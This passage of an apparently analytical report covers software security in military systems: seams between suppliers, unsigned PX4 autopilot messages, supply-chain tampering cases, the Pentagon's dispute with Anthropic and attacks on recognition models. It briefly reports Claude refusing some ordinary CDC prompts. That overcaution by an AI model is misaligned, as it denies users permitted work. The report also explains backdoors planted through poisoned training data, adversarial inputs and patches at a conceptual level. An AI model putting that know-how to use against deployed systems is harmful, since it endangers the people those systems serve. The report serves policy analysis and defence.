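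Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had turned on features that its network software, Lattice, already had but the initial prototype lacked, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*. If so, the technology for controlling access existed, but nobody had required it for the first field test. It also means that the review worked as it should, since it found serious faults in a prototype and prompted repairs within weeks. None of these reports describes an intrusion.

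Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the way Chiulli had raised the problem. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," he said, and suggested getting the right people together for a conversation. The people who need to know about a seam work for different companies, and a written record, though slower than a conversation, is more likely to reach all of them, including those at firms that join later. More firms will join because Anduril plans to keep adding suppliers and replacing products as better ones appear. The Army used to choose all the suppliers at the start and begin again when the system became obsolete.

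### An autopilot that accepts unsigned messages

PX4 is an open-source alternative to ArduPilot, the autopilot software in the ZIR kit. It communicates with ground stations through MAVLink, a set of rules and formats for messages. MAVLink can protect messages by signing them. The sender adds a short code calculated from the message and a secret key, and a receiver with the same key rejects any message whose code doesn't match.

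MAVLink does not require messages to be signed by default. According to the CVE Program's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, anyone with access to the connection can send any message when signing is off, including one that opens a command line on the drone's computer. The entry, published on 31 March, rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 9.3 on a newer one.

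Those scores describe how easy an attack would be for someone with access and how much damage it could do, not how many drones are exposed. The entry lists only a simulation build of PX4 as affected, although its description of the default isn't limited to that build. A military manufacturer may have turned signing on, or may use an encrypted radio that keeps outsiders off the connection. Radio encryption would not help if the attacker had taken over the ground station, because the autopilot would still accept the station's messages. CISA's *PX4 Autopilot* (2026), an advisory from the US civilian cyber defence agency, lists the defence industry among the affected sectors but says the agency knew of no public exploitation.

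PX4's developers are open about this. They provide signing, recommend it for every connection except USB, and publish a security guide for firms that build drones around their software. Turning signing on by default would be safer, but a drone and its ground station must also share a secret key, which only the firm or unit that sets up both can arrange. If the firm or unit assumes that PX4 is secure as delivered, signing stays off, even though the autopilot works as documented.

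### How common these weaknesses are

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) gives a broader picture than the individual cases of NGC2 and PX4, drawing on security tests of American weapons between 2012 and 2017. Testers routinely found vulnerabilities that could cripple a mission. They used fairly simple tools to take control of systems and mostly escaped detection, in part because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. Programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic.

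GAO did not name the weapons and warned that its examples don't apply to every system. It also noted that developers might have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service. But it judged that the known vulnerabilities were probably a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every programme and the tests did not reflect the full range of threats.

This evidence supports the general claim that attackers could break into many weapons more strongly than it supports the claim about seams. One supplier or one crew can fix a badly managed password. GAO did describe conditions in which seams matter. Weapons connect to networks that connect to other systems, and many weapons depend on commercial and open-source software and inherit its flaws. But GAO did not count how many successful attacks depended on a seam between suppliers' software.

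In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, judged 6 of the 12 systems it assessed that fiscal year to be survivable, meaning able to withstand various kinds of enemy action. Of the other six, four were not survivable and two were only partly so, mainly because of vulnerabilities to cyber attack. Over the previous nine years, the office judged 40 of 132 systems survivable, or 30 percent.

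The rise from 30 to 50 percent is encouraging but could be chance. If the true rate were still 30 percent, six or more of 12 systems would be survivable about one time in eight. The office also assesses different weapons each year, so even a real change in the percentage might reflect which systems it assessed.

Seams may also get less testing than the components they join. DOT&E often approves test plans with conditions, and one common reason is that the plan for assessing survivability does not cover all the connected systems. Some tests bar the people playing the attackers from particular networks or subsystems.

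The office now has fewer people to pursue such gaps. Scanlon's Defense News article (2026), *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports GAO's finding that the Pentagon cut the office from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 in 2025, with a partial recovery to 45. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed testing, and Scanlon notes that GAO found a risk but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem.

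### Are such failures inevitable?

Some scholars think better management can reduce failures in complicated systems but never eliminate them. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in the 1980s, concerns systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Tight coupling calls for central control, because small mishaps can grow quickly, but complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand how the system works. An organisation can't fully satisfy both demands, so according to the theory it will eventually have accidents.

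Ding cites a false alarm in 1979, when American missile-warning computers reported a large Soviet nuclear attack. By his account, it happened because someone inserted data from a training tape just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed, a coincidence that would have been hard to predict. Researchers in a rival school study organisations with excellent safety records, such as US Navy submarine and aircraft carrier crews, and attribute their success to experienced operators and a habit of learning from mistakes.

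Ding argues that both schools begin too late, once the system is in service. According to one study he cites, 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions are made when engineers first develop the concept. American military software has usually followed a waterfall process, in which requirements, design, construction and testing come one after another. Operators try the system near the end, when changing the design costs too much. They may then get a confusing display, use the system in ways its designers never considered, or report a fault that nobody is willing to fix.

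Three of his four main cases are accidents. In one of them, the Vincennes shootdown, the display was a problem as well as the track number. Aegis had correct altitude data showing that the airliner was climbing, but its display had no indicator of how quickly an aircraft was rising or falling. Operators had to subtract readings taken at different times themselves, during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s and lost. He recalled that the Navy would review the written requirements and then hold one meeting of a few hours about them. The 153-page official investigation of the shootdown refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

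In the 2003 Iraq war, three of the Patriot system's twelve engagements were with friendly aircraft. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people, and one radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery in response. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles that home in on radars, but nobody had corrected the problem or taught crews about it.

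The third accident is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and an oil tanker, in which ten American sailors died. The McCain had touch-screen controls for steering and thrust, and in backup mode crew members in different parts of the ship could take over the steering. As a result, the crew were confused about which station controlled which propeller. The programme to modernise the system had not consulted the Navy's own specialists in designing equipment for human use. Crews surveyed by the Navy afterwards overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

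Ding contrasts these accidents with the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. The Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which develops programs by repeatedly testing them with users. During the operation, which involved 2,627 flights, the planning tool began to fail under a load its designers had not expected. Liaison officers passed on what users needed, and Kessel Run's engineers made repairs within 12 hours.

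Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone could have foreseen the faults. Normal accident theory explains surprising interactions well, and Ding accepts that Patriot's false missile tracks fit it. But people had already warned about the missing altitude indicator and about Patriot's tendency to misidentify aircraft, and there was time to correct both faults, so it is hard to call those failures inevitable. Ding also suggests that a poor development process can produce needlessly complex systems, in which case the two explanations are compatible.

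Ding's evidence can't show how many accidents better development would prevent. All four cases are American, and the only success is one operation lasting 17 days. A mistake there could have left a transport aircraft without a tanker to refuel it, which is serious but different from firing at the wrong target. Ding also says that continual releases may not suit nuclear command and control.

An attacker who understands two components can try to produce an unlucky combination on purpose. In normal accident theory, that combination happens by chance, perhaps once in many years, but its rarity in ordinary use offers little protection against a deliberate attack. This makes it more urgent to fix the known faults Ding describes, because an attacker may know about them too.

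NGC2 complicates Ding's recommendation. Anduril develops it in short cycles, working for about three weeks before each field test and using soldiers' comments to improve the next version. This is close to what Ding recommends, yet the first prototype lacked basic access controls. Soldiers at a field test will complain about a slow map, but they are unlikely to notice that the system keeps no log. Frequent contact with users makes a program suit them better, but somebody else still has to test its security. The approach is spreading, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* for 2026 describes an increase in weapon programmes' use of modern software methods.

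### Are commercial contractors to blame?

Some critics blame Silicon Valley companies for bringing habits from consumer software into military work. NGC2 lends this criticism some support, because Anduril gave soldiers a working network before turning on important protections. PX4's default of leaving connections unsigned also reflects civilian origins, since unsigned connections are convenient for someone developing a drone on a workbench.

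Traditional defence contractors have also produced comparable failures. Raytheon built Patriot, RCA built Aegis and Northrop Grumman built the McCain's bridge system. GAO's 2018 study covered major weapons programmes whose tests began in 2012, well before Anduril existed. Working slowly doesn't guarantee close attention to users either. Lockheed Martin won a contract in 2006 to modernise the Air Force's air operations centres, and Ding reports that a decade after the requirements were set, the company still had limited engagement with the software's intended users. The Air Force replaced that project with Kessel Run.

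Government developers have trouble with seams too. The Air Force's operations centres use an established system, Increment 10.1, and some also run newer software, Block 20, which includes Kessel Run's suite. DOT&E reports that the Air Force had still not carried out a cyber assessment of Block 20 by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. Testers visited a site that had both, but operational constraints, administrators' decisions and inadequate support from the programme office kept them from collecting usable data on Block 20. DOT&E has recommended assessing the two at the same site to find the vulnerabilities of the combined system. The Air Force is also adding a commercial suite, C2Core Air, to Increment 10.1 as an interim measure, which creates more seams to check.

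Nobody can use these cases to rank the three kinds of developer, because NGC2's faults became public through a leaked memo, while DOT&E's detailed findings on the operations centres are classified. Supporters of faster purchasing point out that soldiers bear a risk when useful equipment arrives late. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Scanlon. That exchange can be sensible when the fault is a map that loads slowly, but it is harder to defend when the fault is in access controls, because an intruder in the command network increases the operational risk the policy is supposed to reduce.

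### A joining layer that the government owns

CSIS proposes that the US military own the software layer that connects different companies' drones, sensors and weapons. Private firms would build it to a problem statement from the military, and it would have to work with any approved supplier's equipment. An Army reconnaissance drone could then direct a Navy strike drone that was nearer the target. CSIS argues that a capability this important should not depend on the decisions of one company's chief executive, or on whether an ally is willing to buy from that company.

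Its model is Ukraine's Delta, which serves a force that uses about 400 types of drone, while the American services and drone makers still have separate systems. In May 2026 the Army brought major contractors to Fort Carson to get their systems communicating through open interfaces. CSIS calls this a step in the right direction but only a patch on a fragmented design.

A common layer could make seams easier to manage. Twelve products that connect only to the layer need twelve connections, compared with up to 66 if they connect directly to each other. The layer's owner could also reject unsigned messages, limit what each application may read and log every user's actions. These rules would apply to all suppliers, so a drone maker could no longer assume that someone else had taken care of these protections.

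Ownership alone would not produce such rules. The government already owns Kessel Run's software, but the Air Force has still not properly assessed it for cyber attack. US Cyber Command has its own project to connect its systems, the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture. DOT&E says testers have not collected enough data to judge whether the combined architecture works or could withstand an attack. An Army official found the faults in the contractors' NGC2 prototype because he had the authority to examine it. Access to the code, the right to test the connections between systems and the power to delay deployment may therefore matter more than who owns the software. A contract can give the government all three without ownership, although ownership would make it easier to replace a supplier that refused to cooperate.

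CSIS presents Delta mainly as evidence that a common layer is useful to soldiers. It does not compare Delta's resistance to attack with that of the separate American systems, although a layer that connects everything is an attractive target. Quitugua (2025), a former Marine Corps pilot who works in commercial cyber security, warns in *Friction, Fog, and Failure in a Software-Defined Force* that designs of this kind risk "centralizing failure" and are often built on the assumption that networks will keep working. Quitugua also says that more than a quarter of the Pentagon's cyber posts are unfilled. A well-defended layer could be safer than dozens of neglected connections, but defending it would require people whom the Pentagon is struggling to hire.

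Quitugua proposes giving units enough local computing power and stored data to continue when the network fails. This would limit the damage from an attack on the layer. But units that need to cooperate while the layer is down would have to exchange information directly, which brings back some of the pairwise joins that the layer was supposed to remove.

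## Supply chains: tampering by attackers and dependence on suppliers

Officials use the phrase "supply-chain risk" for three different problems. Somebody may alter a component before delivery, and an army can install it even after checking every connection between its systems. A supplier may sabotage its own product, or an honest supplier may change its product or stop providing it.

Suppose an outside firm writes the recognition software for the imagined drone. If an intruder breaks into the firm's network and changes the software or poisons its training data without the firm's knowledge, that is tampering, or a supply-chain attack in the usual sense. If the firm itself hides a fault in the software, that is sabotage. Withdrawal happens openly, when the firm goes bankrupt, loses its export licence or changes its terms so that the army can't use the software as planned. Ukraine's dependence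 on the Starlink satellite network raises the same worry.

A supplier can secure its network to make it harder for attackers to tamper with its product, but this does not protect an army against sabotage by the supplier itself, which controls that security. Inspecting the product may reveal both tampering and sabotage. Inspection cannot stop a supplier from withdrawing, so an army also needs a replacement or a contract that obliges the supplier to continue for a time.

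*Examining Supply Chain Risks in Autonomous Weapon Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (Wyatt, 2023) groups the risks by cause. Geostrategic risks come mainly from relations between states, such as a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, or an embargo on rare-earth metals. Technological risks include flaws in the AI systems, uneven quality among many suppliers, and equipment that becomes obsolete during a slow purchasing process. Economic risks include unpredictable prices, a shortage of specialists and the cost of complying with regulations.

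This classification helps with budgeting because it covers losses that involve no attacker. It helps less with choosing a defence, since cyber attacks appear under both the geostrategic and the technological headings. Wyatt also points out that the remedies conflict. Relying on one source gives it leverage over price and terms, but spreading production across many firms and countries gives thieves and saboteurs more places to get in. Dividing the work has one security benefit, since no single supplier knows the whole design.

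### From an open-source library to a drone

An update to the drone's recognition software might begin in OpenCV, a free library of image-processing code. Programmers in many countries propose changes to it, and a few maintainers decide which to accept. Someone at the recognition firm downloads a version of the library and the other packages it needs, then combines them with the firm's own code. A build server compiles this human-readable source code into a file that the drone's computer can run. The firm signs the file and puts it on a distribution server. A technician in the drone unit downloads it to a ground station and loads it onto the drone.

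To sign the file, the firm runs it through a hash function, which reduces it to a short string of digits. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different string. The firm combines the string with a private key that only it holds, and the result is the signature. The drone carries a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. It runs the file it has received through the same hash function and installs the file only if the signature matches the resulting string.

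MAVLink signs messages with a shared secret key, so an enemy who extracts the key from a captured drone can forge messages to any other drone that uses it. In this respect it is less secure than public-key signing of updates, because the public key in a captured drone can't be used to forge them.

A software parts list, known in the industry as a software bill of materials, names the components in the file and their versions. If someone later finds a flaw in one version of a library, the army can look up which of its drones contain it. Signatures and parts lists deal with different problems, and neither covers the whole route:

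| What the attacker does | Does the signature check stop it? | Does the parts list reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds malicious code to the library | No, because the firm signs the altered code | Only after someone discovers the code and names the affected version |
| Substitutes another package when the firm downloads one | No | Yes, if the name or version is unexpected |
| Inserts code on the build server | No, because the firm signs what the server produces | Usually not, because the listed components are the same |
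| Steals the private key | No | No |
| Replaces the file on the distribution server | Yes | Not reliably, because the attacker can copy the old list |
| Replaces the file on the ground station | Yes, if the drone itself does the checking | Not reliably, for the same reason |

In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted code into updates for a widely used network-management program at the build stage. SolarWinds then signed the updates, so customers who checked the signature found it valid. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

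A signature proves who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker may be able to reinstall it unless the drone rejects versions older than its current one. An attacker who can't forge updates may still block genuine ones by disabling the distribution server, leaving drones in the field with the faults those updates would have fixed.

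### Who controls the library

Malicious code in the library itself is hard to catch because it is treated as legitimate at every later step. This happened with XZ Utils, a file-compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Over about three years, one contributor gained the right to approve changes, then planted a backdoor, which in ordinary software means a hidden way past the access controls. Automated security tools missed it, and someone discovered it in 2024 while investigating why a computer was using so much processing power. A parts list would have correctly named XZ Utils but would not have revealed the backdoor.

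Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* concludes from such cases that the Pentagon should examine who controls the open-source projects in its weapons, as well as looking for flaws in the code. Reviewers would ask who can approve changes, which government has legal power over those people, and whether control has recently changed. The United States already restricts equipment from Huawei and ZTE because of foreign control, and the article argues that existing law allows the same reasoning for software. To limit the cost, programme offices would review only the most critical systems, with help from contractors' security staff. They would use build records as well as parts lists, because build records reveal packages that no programmer chose directly but that another package brought in.

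One of the article's examples is easyjson, a library for the programming language Go. In 2025 it attracted scrutiny because of its links to engineers at the Russian company VK, whose chief executive is under American sanctions. Nobody found malicious code in it.

The easyjson and XZ Utils cases therefore support different kinds of review. A search for Russian connections would have flagged easyjson, which appears harmless, but could have missed the XZ Utils contributor, who had earned others' trust through years of work. Monitoring changes of control might have flagged XZ Utils, but volunteers often hand over projects for innocent reasons, so reviewers would have to investigate many false alarms.

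Open-source software also lets outsiders investigate tampering, as one did with XZ Utils, because the code is public. If the maintainers of a library abandon it or turn hostile, an army can keep and maintain its own copy, which a closed product's licence rarely allows. Maintaining a copy takes skilled staff, however, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* accepts that full government control of such software isn't feasible. In the United States, a recent executive order and memorandum made software parts lists optional.

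### Earth Ammit and Taiwan's drone makers

Attackers can also reach a drone manufacturer through the ordinary businesses that serve it. Trend Micro's *Earth Ammit Disrupts Drone Supply Chains Through Coordinated Multi-Wave Attacks in Taiwan* (2025) describes two waves of intrusions in 2023 and 2024 by a group the security company calls Earth Ammit.

The first wave, VENOM, hit software service providers and technology companies in Taiwan, and heavy industry in South Korea. The intruders entered through flaws in web servers and kept their access with freely available tools, which gave investigators few clues to the intruders' identity. They then copied the databases that store a Windows network's user accounts and password hashes. The stolen credentials helped them reach the providers' customers.

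The second wave, TIDRONE, targeted those customers, concentrating on Taiwan's military and satellite industries, including drone makers. The group reached customers through their providers in two ways. It inserted malicious code into legitimate software that the customers received, and it sent malware through connections they already trusted, such as the tools a provider uses to manage their computers remotely. Code signing would not stop the second method, which does not alter the provider's software and so leaves its signature valid.

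Several victims used the same enterprise resource planning software, which businesses use to manage orders, stock and accounts. When Trend Micro first reported the intrusions in 2024, it could say only that this software might be a route in. Its researchers then contacted the software's maker and found evidence of the earlier wave. A drone company might guard its flight software closely but never consider its accounting system part of the drone's attack surface.

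Once inside, the group installed custom programs that ran only in memory, leaving no file on the disk for antivirus software to find. It switched off security tools, collected more passwords and took screenshots. Trend Micro lists credentials and screenshots as the stolen data, and suspects espionage because drone makers hold sensitive information.

Neither of the company's reports describes altered flight software or a drone that misbehaved. The published evidence is of spying, although Trend Micro's title and The Record's headline, *Chinese-speaking hackers disrupt drone supply chains in Taiwan, researchers say*, both use the word "disrupt". An intruder with an engineer's password might go on to reach a build server, so the campaign shows a plausible route to tampering, but not that anyone completed it.

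The group's identity is also uncertain. Its working hours and file timestamps fit a time zone that covers both China and Taiwan. Its methods resemble those of Dalbit, a suspected Chinese state group, but Trend Micro has not made a definitive attribution.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used its legal powers over supply-chain risk against Anthropic, an American company whose model Claude was then part of the Maven targeting system. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

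Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, while negotiating over a new platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing laws.

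On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within days, Anthropic was formally designated a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

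The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. He also complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and said, "I think we are very close here."

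Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the Pentagon in court, argues that a supplier can pose a problem without being hostile. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the problem is the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander planning an operation needs to know whether the software will do the job.

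### Whether Anthropic could alter a deployed model

Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it could not carry out the sabotage Michael described, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Anthropic hands over a finished model that runs on systems the company can't access, so it can't see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A deployed model doesn't change on its own, which contradicts the memo's warning that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. To alter Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government eventually backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a backdoor, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

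This evidence applies to models on servers that the supplier doesn't control. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers could replace the model overnight.

Anthropic does influence Claude's behaviour earlier, through training. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's acknowledgement that it builds restrictions into the model, and noted that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to the court, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

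The remaining risk therefore comes from the next model, which Anthropic could train to refuse more military tasks or decline to supply. The Pentagon's tests would probably reveal frequent refusals. They would be less likely to find hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, whichever company supplied the model.

### Two courts and two statutes

On 27 August the California judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252, the statute in that case, covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or otherwise subvert it. The judge found no reasonable basis for believing that Anthropic would do this, and noted that officials were still discussing work with the company on its newer model, Mythos. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon remained free to buy from other suppliers.

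The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. It applied a different statute, section 4713, which covers manipulation by "any person" and doesn't mention an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

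The different wording explains only part of the disagreement. The California judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for criticism, whereas the appeals court found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond.

If a restriction that a supplier openly declares counts as manipulation, a law about tampering and sabotage also covers a disagreement over terms of sale. Anthropic argues that this reading would give the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's words described different threats.

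The majority's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that refuses a task during an operation fails the user whatever its maker's motives. But an army can read a declared restriction before it buys and plan around it, which it can't do with a hidden fault. Excluding a supplier as a security threat is also a much stronger response than choosing a different supplier.

The government's own account of the section 3252 designation also fits a contract dispute better than a fear of sabotage. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the court the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. Yet a company intent on sabotage could plant flaws in that software.

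On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

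### Second suppliers

The Pentagon has largely replaced Claude. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that Maven had switched months earlier, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. An order of 5 March gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so the work was slightly late. Half a year is quick for military purchasing, but if Anthropic had stopped supplying Claude at once, it would have been a long time to go without a critical tool in a war.

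Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. He added that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the change as a success, but his argument for having several suppliers doesn't depend on which model is best.

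A second supplier reduces the risk that an army will be left without one, but it can increase the risk of tampering. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two suppliers has a 5 percent chance of withdrawing in a given year, independently of the other. The chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If each also has an independent 5 percent chance of letting an intruder in, and the army runs both products on the same network, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 percent, almost double the figure for one supplier. The risks are unlikely to be fully independent, because two firms may use the same open-source library or cloud provider, and one attack or failure can then affect both.

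The army can avoid some of the extra exposure by keeping the second product tested but disconnected. It then pays for software it rarely uses and has to repeat the tests whenever either product changes.

### Certification and domestic parts

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme checks how contractors protect sensitive government information on their own networks. Earth Ammit got in through flawed web servers and stolen passwords, so such requirements address a real weakness. But they would have to cover the service provider as well as the drone maker, and they wouldn't reach volunteers who maintain a software library, because those volunteers don't hold defence contracts. Certifying a company's network also doesn't prove that its product is safe, since a certified firm can unknowingly ship a library with a backdoor in it.

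Wyatt says that certification in general is often necessary but can be slow and expensive. A small drone company has fewer sales than a large contractor to spread the cost over. If the requirements drive small firms out, the army will depend more on the remaining suppliers and be more exposed if one withdraws. Concentrating the strictest checks on firms that can alter flight software or hold signing keys would limit this effect, though Earth Ammit's use of business software shows that these firms aren't always easy to identify.

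Buying domestic components is most useful against foreign embargoes, but it would have done little in the cases above. Earth Ammit reached Taiwanese manufacturers through service providers in Taiwan, and Anthropic is an American company, so the Pentagon was already buying domestically. Wyatt adds that even a country that makes its own key components can lose access to the raw materials.

Domestic production also takes time to build up. The Snake Island Institute estimates that Ukraine still imports most of its flight controllers, so an immediate ban on foreign parts would halt most of its drone production during a war. A gradual change would disrupt production less, and it could start with the parts most useful to an attacker, which are those that run software or hold keys.

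For a model that runs on the military's own servers, a contract may offer cheaper protection against withdrawal by giving the army the right to keep using the installed version for a fixed period after any dispute. Since a deployed model doesn't change on its own, it would continue to work while the army prepared a replacement, although it would gradually fall behind newer models. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier, and Hegseth's order declaring the company a risk also called for it to provide up to six more months of service.

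## Attacks on the trained model: deceptive inputs, poisoned data and hidden triggers

A military recognition model may do what an enemy wants even if the army buys from a supplier it trusts, checks every signature and finds no bug in the code. The model's behaviour depends on the numbers set in training, and an attacker can exploit or influence those while the code runs as intended. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas poisoned data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model.

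Training searches for the numbers, usually written θ, that make the model's total error on its training examples as small as possible:

choose θ to minimise the sum of L(f_θ(x), y) over all training pairs (x, y)

Here x is an image, y is the label people gave it, and f_θ(x) is the model's answer. L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets further from the label.

With a deceptive input, which researchers call an adversarial example, the attacker changes the input x while the system is in use and leaves the model's parameters θ alone. Poisoning changes the training pairs and therefore θ. It can make the model worse in general, or it can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning, but someone with access to the finished model can edit θ directly. Fog or an unfamiliar viewing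 angle may cause the same wrong answers as any of these attacks without an attacker.

### Searching for a deceptive input

To make a deceptive input, the attacker keeps the model fixed and searches for a small change to the image, δ, that makes the loss as large as possible:

choose δ to maximise L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

The limit ε keeps the change too faint for a person to notice.

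A simplified model shows why faint changes can be enough. Suppose the score for "tank" is a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel brightnesses, each between 0 and 1, with weights of either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.0001. Random changes of that size to every pixel mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.03 in total. But if an attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens all the others by the same amount, every change lowers the score, and it falls by 10. Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes enough like a weighted sum for the same method to work. A detector can therefore tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail on a crafted image that looks no noisier.

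The attacker needs to know which way to change each pixel, and the exact changes depend on the model's weights. It might extract these from a captured drone if the software isn't encrypted. Otherwise, it can find a change that fools a similar, freely available model and hope it fools the real one too. It could also send the real model many images and watch how the scores change, but it can hardly do that to a drone in flight.

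### Distance, angle, light and sensors

On a battlefield, the attacker usually can't edit the picture inside the enemy's camera. It can change only the scene, for example with a printed or painted pattern called a patch. The patch, p, has to work from wherever the drone happens to be, so the search becomes:

choose p to maximise the average of L(f_θ(t(x, p)), y) over many viewing conditions t

Each t stands for one combination of distance, angle and lighting. A patch that does well on average is usually less effective from any single position than one made for that position alone. It is also visible to the naked eye.

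A camera picks up less of a patch's detail as distance increases. Suppose a drone's camera has 640 pixels across a 32-degree field of view. At 100 metres each pixel covers about 9 centimetres, so a patch one metre wide fills about 11 pixels. At 500 metres it fills about two, too few to show a fine pattern. A patch that starts to work at 100 metres may be too late to stop a pilot from choosing the vehicle, although it could still disturb last-mile guidance. Viewed from 60 degrees to one side, the patch looks half as wide, and it may not be visible at all from overhead. Shade, dust and a low sun also change its colours.

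A second sensor can make the attack harder still. A thermal camera responds to heat, so a printed pattern at an even temperature may hardly show. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, registers a printed sheet as a flat surface whatever is printed on it. The benefit depends on how the system combines its sensors. Suppose a patch hides a vehicle from the daylight camera half the time, and the thermal camera independently misses it 10 percent of the time. If either detection is enough to raise an alert, the vehicle escapes 5 percent of the time. If the system requires both, as a designer might choose to avoid false alarms, the vehicle escapes 55 percent of the time.

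Attacks on trained models have often worked better in controlled demonstrations than in real conditions. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center warned that a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light. Researchers have made a sweater whose pattern hides its wearer from detection software, but according to the Dakota Digital Academy, it works only in a controlled setting and generally fails against real surveillance. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, criticizes research on these attacks more broadly because most demonstrations took place in laboratories where the researchers had complete control over the data.

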